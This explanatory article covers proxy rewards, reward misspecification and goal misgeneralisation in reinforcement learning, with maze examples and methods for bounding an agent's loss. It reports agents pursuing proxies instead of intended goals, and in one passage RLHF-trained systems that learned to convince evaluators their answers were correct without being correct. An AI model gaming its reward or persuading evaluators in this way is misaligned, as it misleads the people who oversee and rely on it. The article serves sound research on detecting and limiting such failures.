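# Proxy rewards under distribution shift: how much performance a reinforcement learning agent can lose

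## Environments, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. The intended reward is a function that gives high scores to the behaviour the designer wants. A proxy reward is a different function that gives high scores to nearly the same behaviour in the situations that training covers. An agent that follows the proxy can score close to the maximum throughout training and then do badly in situations where the two functions reward different behaviour. The practical question is how large the loss in performance can get, and whether a designer can put an upper limit on it before deployment.

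Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study the problem with a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In nearly all of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner require the same moves. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still go there when the cheese is somewhere else. The set-up is adapted from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training and found that the agent still headed there when they placed the cheese at random.

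### Return and regret

One such maze is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here, a state consists of the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and cheese. The actions are moves in the four directions, and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it is. Reaching the cheese earns one point and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 128 steps.

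A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

One complete maze, with its walls, starting square and cheese position, is an environment (some papers say "level"). Training draws environments from one probability distribution and deployment draws them from another. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses much the same arrangement, with separate sets of training and testing contexts, and treats the gap in performance between them as one measure of generalisation. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for an environment θ, always under the intended reward:

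G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

The mouse starts in the centre of an open five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. A reward earned on the first move is undiscounted, so reaching the cheese on move d gives a return of 0.9^(d − 1). The corner is four moves away. In the second maze the cheese lies two squares to the right of the mouse.

| Cheese | What the mouse does | Moves to cheese | Return | Regret |
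|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | Shortest path to the corner | 4 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Two squares right | Straight to the cheese | 2 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Two squares right | Corner first, then the cheese | 10 | 0.387 | 0.513 |
| Two squares right | Corner, then stays there | Never | 0 | 0.900 |

Suppose the proxy gives one point the first time the agent reaches the corner. An agent that then goes on to the cheese and one that stays in the corner both earn a proxy return of 0.729, but under the intended reward the first loses 0.513 and the second loses 0.9. Knowing that an agent is optimal under the proxy is therefore not enough to determine its loss, and a cautious bound has to assume the larger loss.

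Averaging over a distribution of mazes is simple when the policy can see the whole maze, because a single policy can take the best route in every one. Average regret is the best attainable average return minus the policy's own. When the agent sees only part of the maze, two mazes may look identical but require opposite moves, and every policy then has some regret that training cannot remove.

Regret also leaves open whether an outcome does any harm. The mouse with a regret of 0.9 leaves the cheese uneaten, which is what would have happened had nobody deployed a mouse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to regret on this ground and measure performance from a baseline value instead, the return when no agent is deployed. Anything below the baseline is detrimental. To express how detrimental, they add an orthogonal value, the expected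 return of a very simple random sequence of states that carries no information about the designer's preferences. It stands roughly for a world stripped of the benefits of past human effort. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In their grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that earned 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit, regardless of how much a perfect agent could have earned. They also reject the lowest possible return as a reference point because it describes a capable agent that aims to do harm, while the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A bound on regret therefore limits forgone performance, and interpreting it as a limit on harm also requires a baseline.

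### Two routes to the same loss

An agent can come to pursue a proxy because the designer trained it on one, which is called reward misspecification. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The intended reward is a short total commute, but a designer might reasonably reward average speed, since the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimised speed, commutes became worse than under the ordinary driving policy they had started from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of them correct.

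In goal misgeneralisation, an agent also ends up pursuing a proxy, even though its training reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues gave an agent 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. The mouse is another example, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reward it only for cheese. The corner proxy is the analyst's description of what the mouse acts as if it wanted, and is never used as a reward in training.

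An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can lose more reward than one that simply breaks down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck and lost little reward. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the bot and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Moving randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward in the new setting. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, which excludes failures from inability.

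The two routes may cause the same loss under the intended reward, but they need different remedies. More training in mazes with the cheese moved will penalise the corner rule if the reward is right, but reinforce it if the reward is wrong in exactly those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare environments where the proxy is misleading, and concede that real reward functions may fail in such cases.

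The two routes can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly from it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat a learning proxy as a loss function (the score that training minimises) together with a data distribution, either of which can cause the gap. Their example, a self-driving car that learns to imitate people, has both problems. The loss function is flawed because people roll through stop signs. The data distribution is a problem because some obstacles are so rare that a model can give even odds to hitting one and steering round it with almost no effect on its average loss. A model that is slightly better than another on wide empty roads and much worse at hazards can therefore have the lower average loss.

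### Two kinds of distribution shift

Moving the cheese is a change in the environments, and the mouse does not cause it. A designer who can guess where the cheese might be can build mazes with cheese in those places in advance.

The other kind of shift comes from the policy's own optimisation, and can occur even when the users and their prompts stay the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and responses, while the optimised policy produces another, which may contain responses that were rare or absent in the original data. The reward model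 may score these responses inaccurately even if it fits the original data well.

Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1{the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t}]

A policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy measure, apart from the constant factor 1 − γ. Laidlaw and colleagues count a function as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as a chatbot before it is trained on feedback. Since the correlation is an average over those visits, it doesn't limit how much the proxy and the true reward can differ in states the base policy never reaches. Optimisation shifts the occupancy measure towards high proxy reward, including places where the proxy is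 high only by mistake.

Self-inflicted shift can occur without misspecification and can cause misgeneralisation, just as a changed environment can. In a grid game designed by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroys any monster that hits it. The reward is correct. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields instead of concentrating on apples. By destroying the monsters, it had put itself in a situation that was rare in its training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

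### Tolerance and the worst case

Training has finite computing power, so it stops before it reaches a perfect policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this by assuming that training may return any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

A policy that is close to optimal in training can fall far short of the optimum in deployment. In this example, 99 per cent of training mazes are the five-by-five grid with the cheese in the corner, and 1 per cent are the version with the cheese to the right. The best policy averages 0.7307, and the policy that goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.7217. The difference is 0.009, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce either policy. If the proportions are reversed in deployment, the best policy averages 0.898 and the corner policy 0.007, a difference of 0.89.

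Perfect optimisation would remove the corner policy in this example, because that policy is strictly worse even if only 1 per cent of the mazes are informative. Perfect optimisation would not help if the cheese were always in the corner. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both give the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). They prove that if the two objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, a training method that may return any agent optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective after the shift.

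The "may" in that result marks a worst-case statement, which means that at least one of the policies training could return under the stated assumptions is bad, with no probability attached. In practice, the policy that emerges depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the network, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that score equally well. Langosco and colleagues therefore treat the existence of a suitable proxy as necessary for goal misgeneralisation but far from sufficient.

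Predicting a typical run is a separate, empirical question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour. They found that shape usually guided the agents' later choices more than colour did, and that preferences from an early stage of training persisted through a later one. The tolerance model would not predict either finding.

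The worst case gives a guarantee that does not depend on inductive bias. If every policy within the tolerance ε of the optimum has a deployment regret of at most 0.1, then so does any trained policy within that tolerance, whatever network or algorithm produced it. This bound may be far too pessimistic for a typical run. It also applies only if the run got within ε of the optimum, and checking that requires knowing, or at least bounding, the best attainable return. For the mouse, a shortest-path algorithm can compute that return exactly, but few tasks outside mazes have such an algorithm.

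## Finding the environments where the proxy misleads

To bound the mouse's loss, a designer first has to separate the mazes in which heading for the corner costs nothing from those in which it can cost the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give definitions that do this for any environment θ and any pair of rewards. Let Π*(θ) be the set of policies with the highest possible return in θ under the intended reward, and Π̃*(θ) the corresponding set under the proxy. The environment is non-distinguishing if

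Π̃*(θ) ⊆ Π*(θ),

which means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward. It is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of at least zero, if at least one policy in Π̃*(θ) has a regret greater than C.

Both definitions depend on a single number, the largest regret of any proxy-optimal policy:

L(θ) = max G(π; θ), where the maximum runs over the policies in Π̃*(θ).

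An environment is non-distinguishing when L(θ) = 0 and C-distinguishing when L(θ) > C. In the five-by-five maze with the cheese two squares to the right, the worst proxy-optimal policy stays in the corner, so L(θ) = 0.9 and the maze is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9. The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because a given proxy-optimal policy may do better than the worst one.

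### Why the definitions compare optimal policies

Comparing the two reward functions value by value, though simpler, wouldn't measure how differently they make an agent behave. A proxy that gives 10 points wherever the intended reward gives 1 leads to exactly the same moves. But two rewards that differ on only two squares of a maze can send the mouse to opposite ends of it, if those are the squares with the points.

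Because the label "non-distinguishing" depends on optimal policies alone, it rules out a loss only for agents that optimise the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues cite a broader definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), who call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Suppose a maze offers three routes. Route A earns 1 under both rewards, route B earns 0.9 under the intended reward and 0.5 under the proxy, and route C earns 0.1 under the intended reward and 0.99 under the proxy. The pair is hackable because of B and C, but the maze is non-distinguishing because A is best under both. An agent that optimises the proxy perfectly loses nothing, but one that stops 0.01 short of the proxy's optimum may take route C and lose 0.9 of the intended reward.

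The definition of a non-distinguishing environment is also asymmetric, since it requires every policy that is optimal for the proxy to be optimal for the intended reward, but not the reverse. In a maze where walls seal off the cheese but the corner is open, every policy earns zero under the intended reward. Every policy is therefore optimal for it, including those that go to the corner, so the maze is non-distinguishing. If the designer had wanted the mouse in the corner and the cheese were the proxy, the same maze would be distinguishing, because a policy that never visits the corner would be optimal for the proxy but not for the intended reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the asymmetry because they want to know whether training in an environment can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy, which can't happen in a non-distinguishing environment.

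With C = 0, the two classes cover every environment. With a larger C, they leave out environments where the proxy reduces performance by no more than C (0 < L ≤ C). The shares α and β don't account for this gap, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues define α as the probability that a training environment is C-distinguishing and assume that the rest are non-distinguishing. They define β the same way for deployment. A designer who picks a positive C should check that assumption and report the share of environments in the gap separately.

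### Three maze tasks

In all three tasks, the maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. Cheese in the Corner is the task from the previous section. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, the proxy rewards reaching the dish, and the episode ends when the mouse collects either object. The table below gives the class of each kind of layout with C = 0.

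| Task | Layout | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Cheese in the corner, reachable | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other |
| Corner | Cheese in the corner, walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns zero under both rewards |
| Corner | Cheese elsewhere, both reachable | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
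| Corner | Cheese elsewhere, corner walled off | Distinguishing | Every policy is optimal for the proxy |
| Corner | Cheese elsewhere, walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy is optimal for the intended reward |
| Dish | Cheese on the dish | Non-distinguishing | Both rewards favour the same path |
| Dish | Cheese and dish apart, both reachable | Distinguishing | Collecting the dish ends the episode |
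| Dish | Cheese reachable only through the dish | Non-distinguishing | No policy can collect the cheese |

The least intuitive distinguishing mazes are those where the mouse can't reach the corner. No policy can earn any proxy reward there, so all policies tie for the best proxy return, including one that avoids the cheese. That policy makes the maze distinguishing, although a real corner-seeking mouse might wander into the cheese by accident. A maze is distinguishing for the same reason if the only way to the corner leads through the cheese, because eating the cheese ends the episode.

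Ties between proxy-optimal policies matter less in Cheese on a Dish than in the corner task. In the corner task, a mouse that has reached the corner can still go on to the cheese, so some proxy-optimal policies reach the cheese late and others never reach it. In Cheese on a Dish, when the dish is reachable, every proxy-optimal policy takes a shortest path to it and forfeits the cheese. The proxy causes no loss when the cheese is behind the dish, even though the two goals seem to conflict most sharply there. The mouse cannot get the intended reward in that layout whatever it does.

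In Cheese in the Corner, no maze falls between the classes for most values of C, because the worst proxy-optimal policy loses either nothing or the whole return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999, and no shortest path in a grid of this size is longer than 128 moves. The loss in any distinguishing maze is therefore at least 0.999¹²⁷, or about 0.88.

Keys and Chests is harder to classify. The mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The proxy gives 1 − η points for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose the mouse stands in a small corridor between two keys, one on each adjacent square, with a single chest just beyond the right-hand key. With γ = 0.9, the best policy takes the right-hand key and opens the chest on move 2, for a return of 0.9. If η is 0.1, the proxy's best policy takes the left-hand key first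 and opens the chest on move 4, for an intended return of 0.729. L is then 0.171, which puts the corridor in the gap if C is 0.2. If η is 0.9, the detour lowers the return even under the proxy, so the same corridor is non-distinguishing.

A layout's class therefore depends on the exact weights of a proxy that the analyst made up and on the position of every key and chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximate it by counting keys and chests. They treat layouts with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing, since the mouse needs every key anyway, and layouts with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing, since most of the keys are useless. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a maze in which all ten keys lie on the best path through the chests.

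Even the corner task is approximate in practice, because they count a maze as distinguishing whenever the cheese is away from the corner, without checking that the mouse can reach it. In about 7 per cent of the mazes from their distinguishing generator, it can't. A training mix with a nominal α of 10 per cent therefore has a true α of at most about 9.3 per cent, and a nominal β of 100 per cent is at most 93. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing whether or not they can be solved. About 18 per cent of them are unsolvable, a higher share because a corner has only two neighbouring squares and both are walls in roughly one maze in 16.

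### A procedure for finding them

For a new task, a designer can look for distinguishing environments in four steps.

1. List candidate proxies. Anything that regularly accompanies the goal in training is a candidate: a location, another object, a subgoal such as collecting keys, a habitual route. Write each one down as a reward function.
2. Build environments that separate each candidate from the intended reward. For the corner, move the cheese away and keep both places reachable, so that the result doesn't rest on a tie among all policies.
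3. Solve each environment under both rewards. The intended reward gives the best attainable return. For the proxy, work out which actions are optimal in each state and delete the rest. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is proxy-optimal, and the one with the lowest intended return is the worst case.
4. Record the difference between the two intended returns, which is L(θ), together with the proxy and the change that exposed it.

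In step 2, changing the walls can be as useful as moving the objects. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related problem, where a learner infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and chooses the expert's environments. Seeing how the expert acts in the same state under different rules of movement can distinguish the true reward from other plausible ones.

Step 3 takes little computation in mazes. *jaxgmg*, a code library that includes all three tasks, can find the shortest path between every pair of squares in about 1,350 mazes of this size per second on a laptop. Keys and Chests takes more work because the order of collection matters, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare 21,600 possible sequences for each layout. For tasks without an exact solver, a designer has to train one agent on each reward and compare the agents, which only approximates L.

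He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automated much of this search for a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. Their reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. The designer picks weights that work in a few traffic scenes. The algorithm treats those weights as evidence about the intended reward and keeps many other weightings that would explain the designer's choice. It then samples new scenes and shows the designer the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights, and the designer revises the reward. The method replaces a hand-written list of proxies with every reward that the six features can express, and the designer never has to write down the intended reward in full.

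With simulated designers, the method reached a good reward faster than presenting scenes at random or presenting the most crowded ones. One of its scenes was a nearly empty road with two other cars, on which the current reward led to a crash. He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The rewards the experts designed with the method's scenes caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in new scenes. Some of the scenes the experts rated as the worst failures involved no violation. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, and a search for collisions alone would not have found them.

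Planning takes the most computation, because the algorithm must solve a planning problem for each pair of candidate reward and candidate scene. With 1,000 of each, that is a million problems per round. He and Dragan also offer no guarantee that the search will find an edge case when one exists.

### Estimating how common they are

To estimate α, the designer draws n new environments independently at random from the training distribution, classifies each one, and counts the distinguishing ones. The designer can't use the environments built in step 2 for this, because they were chosen for being distinguishing.

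Suppose there are none. If the true share is α, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of α at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean sample of 3,000 mazes, which the laptop solves in a little over two seconds, is therefore still compatible with a share of 0.1 per cent. In the main corner experiments, domain randomisation draws roughly 1.6 million mazes over a full training run, so 0.1 per cent would be about 1,600 mazes.

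*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to the failure rates of trained policies. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. When some failures do occur, it uses Clopper–Pearson limits, which ask how high or low the true rate could be before the observed count became too unlikely. For 3,000 draws, these limits are as follows, each at 95 per cent confidence:

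| Distinguishing environments found | Share in the sample | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.002% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.027% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.18% | 0.56% |

The lower limit is the cautious choice for α, because only distinguishing environments penalise the proxy in training, and a clean sample leaves open the possibility that training contains none. For β, the cautious choice is the upper limit, because the losses in deployment occur in these environments. The arithmetic is the same, but the sample has to come from deployment, which usually hasn't started. Records from a pilot or from human operators may be used instead if the draws are close to independent, which successive seconds of one drive are not. Without any such sample, the safe assumption is that β = 1.

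An upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the use of the 3/n rule in drug trials, points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it really is. When the rule is applied to a subgroup, n is the size of that subgroup. If only 100 of the 3,000 mazes have a long path to the cheese, finding no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent among mazes of that kind.

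If a designer checks 20 proxies on the same n mazes and no maze is distinguishing for any of them, the limit of 3/n covers all 20 at once, because it applies to the chance of drawing a maze that is distinguishing for at least one proxy. If distinguishing mazes turn up for some proxies but not others, quoting 3/n for each of the others overstates the confidence that all those limits hold, because any one of them could be wrong. Dividing the permitted 5 per cent error among the 20 proxies raises each limit to about 6/n, or 0.2 per cent for 3,000 draws. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the general problem of bounding the probabilities of many rare events absent from the sample.

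### Proxies missing from the list

The procedure's main weakness is that each of these figures applies only to a named proxy. A sample can contain no distinguishing environments for any proxy on the list but many for a proxy that nobody listed.

Adding environments to eliminate one proxy can leave a narrower one in place. Suppose the designer moves the cheese around within the five-by-five block of squares nearest the corner. These mazes distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner, but not from following the rule "go to the cheese if it is in that block, and otherwise go to the corner". That rule earns full reward in all of these mazes and fails when the cheese is anywhere else in the grid.

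Some proxies are also hard to guess from the training environments. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training. The agents' choices were far from random, and a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairings held back from the fit. But training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value an agent placed on another. When the goals of two successive stages shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A designer who listed only the features of the latest goal would miss these effects. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history, so a designer could use it to add to the list, at least for agents as simple as theirs.

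Examining trained agents to see which proxies they follow is of limited help, because unusual agents can be rare. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that about 1 in 500 agents were outliers in how they learned to solve a maze task. At that rate, a designer would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest a way to measure how much a designer's list of requirements leaves out. They treat the requirements as random draws from a larger population, train a model on some of them, and test it on fresh ones. A model that does much worse on the fresh requirements has learned something that the training requirements did not rule out. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. Few designers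 could write that many by hand, so they would need a generator, and the result would hold only for the kinds of requirement it can produce.

A designer can also search without a list of candidate proxies, by looking for environments where the agent's own regret is high. This requires a reliable intended reward and a good estimate of the best attainable return. It can expose a proxy that nobody listed, if the designer can build an environment that reveals it.

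## Estimating the loss in a single environment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat C as a given constant, so a designer who applies their definitions has to work out how large the loss in an environment can be. The loss depends on how much intended return the environment offers and how much of it a policy can give up while staying optimal for the proxy. An agent that follows the proxy can lose all of the intended return in Cheese on a Dish, but loses only 0.171 out of 0.9 in the corridor with two keys.

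A solver can compute the worst loss L(θ) exactly in a maze, but in a larger task the designer may have only the two reward functions, or an estimate of how far apart they are. An upper bound on L(θ) derived from the rewards is still useful, because if the bound is at most C, the environment can't be C-distinguishing.

### A limit from the largest difference in reward

Let d be the largest difference between the intended reward and the proxy on any single step. Write V(π) for a policy's return under the intended reward and Ṽ(π) for its return under the proxy. For any one policy, the two returns differ by at most

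|V(π) − Ṽ(π)| ≤ d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ).

Now let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̃ the best under the proxy. Then

V(π*) ≤ Ṽ(π*) + d/(1 − γ) ≤ Ṽ(π̃) + d/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̃) + 2d/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than π̃ under the proxy. The regret of π̃ is therefore at most 2d/(1 − γ). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove both parts of this argument in *STARC*, the second for any two policies. An agent that switches to a policy with an equal or higher proxy return can lose at most 2d/(1 − γ), even if neither policy is optimal.

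Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and d is 0.01. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the regret is at most 2d/(1 − γ) = 2. If returns are rescaled so that the largest is 1, the limit on regret is 0.02, which equals 2d for any discount factor.

An agent can lose the full 2 through a single choice between two jobs. Suppose the first job gives 0.51 per step under the intended reward and the second gives 0.49, but the proxy gives 0.50 for both. The proxy is off by only 0.01 for each job, but because the proxy rewards are equal, the agent may choose the second job and lose 0.02 on every step. No tighter limit is therefore possible without more information about the environment. If training doesn't reach the highest possible proxy return, the designer has to add that shortfall to the limit.

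The limit is useful only if the proxy is accurate everywhere. It depends on the largest difference between the proxy and the true reward on any transition, including transitions that never occurred in training, whereas fitting a reward to data controls only the average error. The corner proxy differs from the cheese reward by 1 at both the corner and the cheese, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is 20, although the mouse can earn at most 0.9 in this maze.

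Small errors in a simulator can matter even more than small errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies an inequality by Lobel and Parr (2024) to a model of the environment with slightly wrong transition probabilities. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most 0.001. Under the inequality, a policy's return in the model can still be wrong by about 9, out of a maximum of 100. A loss computed exactly in a simulator therefore needs a margin for the simulator's errors.

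### Why numerical distance can mislead

Scaling up a reward changes its values but not the agent's choices. Skalse and colleagues point out that two rewards can also be close in value and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as a very small reward and its negative do. The per-step limit still holds in that case because the agent has little to lose in absolute terms, but it may lose all of it.

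Potential-based shaping can also change a reward greatly without any loss. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number, and adds a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode, the terms in the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs. The first step's bonus adds γΦ(s₁), the second step's discounted bonus subtracts it, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

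Suppose the cheese is two squares to the right in the maze, γ = 0.9, and the potential is −10 times the number of moves to the cheese. A mouse that walks straight to the cheese earns bonuses of 11 and 10, for a discounted total of 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. A mouse that paces forever between the centre and the square to its left earns −7 and 12 in turn, which also gives a discounted total of 20. The true loss is zero, but the per-step limit would allow a loss of 300, because the bonus can reach 15 on a single step in this grid.

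When an episode stops at time T, the cancellation leaves a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T), which can favour one ending over another unless the potential is zero wherever episodes end. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping is the only safe term to add. For any other term, there is some reward and transition rule for which the old and new rewards have no optimal policy in common.

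A proxy that is almost right can also favour the wrong behaviour. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy equals the intended reward except at an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards a terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a reward of M, and the proxy wrongly gives M/20 at the instrumental goal. Suppose M is 100 and, after each visit to the terminal goal, the agent must spend about 100 steps in an ordinary state that gives no reward. An agent that keeps returning to the terminal goal averages about 1 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives 5 per step under the proxy but nothing under the intended reward.

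The proxy's error here is only 5 per cent of the largest reward, but it is five times the highest average reward any agent can earn. A designer should therefore compare d with the attainable return. A few large rewards can make that return look higher than it is.

### How EPIC and STARC correct for this

EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose. It first removes shaping. From the reward for each transition, it subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, and it adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next one. Any potential cancels out, up to a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a set of transitions that the designer chooses and weights. The distance is

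D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, whose EPIC distance is 0.27. Both lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, so an analyst who only watched trained agents could take them for equivalent. But if the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid falling.

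EPIC limits the regret of a proxy-optimal policy to

16K × ‖R‖₂ × D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the intended reward function. K is a number large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage of a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, K could be as high as 25² × 4 = 2,500, and the limit would then be useless unless D were tiny.

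Poor coverage can also hide an error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. With coverage from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half the 0.036 of a reward learned by regression. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.47, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 only when the coverage mixed random movement with an expert's.

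STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also depend on the environment's transition rule. If an action has several possible outcomes, a designer can move reward from one outcome to another without changing the expected reward, and no policy's return changes. In a maze where moves always succeed, rewards for impossible moves don't affect any policy's return. A STARC distance removes the effects of such changes and of shaping, divides each reward by a measure of its size, and compares what remains. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

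Both distances give an upper bound on regret, but EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Skalse and colleagues show the problem by taking a reward and its negative, shrinking both until they are tiny, and adding the same large component to each. This component, such as a payment for an impossible move, makes no difference to any policy's return. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is then almost zero because it mostly reflects the shared component, even though the rewards still rank policies in opposite orders.

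STARC limits the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For one version of STARC, the limit follows directly from the per-step argument. Divide each reward, after removing shaping and irrelevant payments, by its gap between best and worst returns, and let d be the largest per-step difference that remains. Then

regret ÷ (best return − worst return) ≤ 2d/(1 − γ).

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the loss. If the STARC distance is large, there are two policies such that switching from the first to the second does not lower the proxy return but loses a correspondingly large share of the intended return. Neither policy has to be optimal for the proxy, so the distance can be positive even when an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly loses nothing, as in the three-route maze from the previous section.

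| Measure | Changes it ignores | Depends on the transition rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest per-step difference | None | No | Loss from above, in units of reward |
| EPIC | Scale, shaping | No | Loss from above, relative to the size of the reward function |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, irrelevant payments | Yes | Loss from above and below, relative to the range of returns |

EPIC is deliberately independent of the transition rule, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. This independence also means that EPIC cannot give a lower limit on regret. As Gleave and colleagues note, if an environment moves the agent at random whatever it does, every policy earns the same and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. A designer who uses STARC has to compute it with the deployment environment's transition rule, and recompute it for each environment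 with a different rule.

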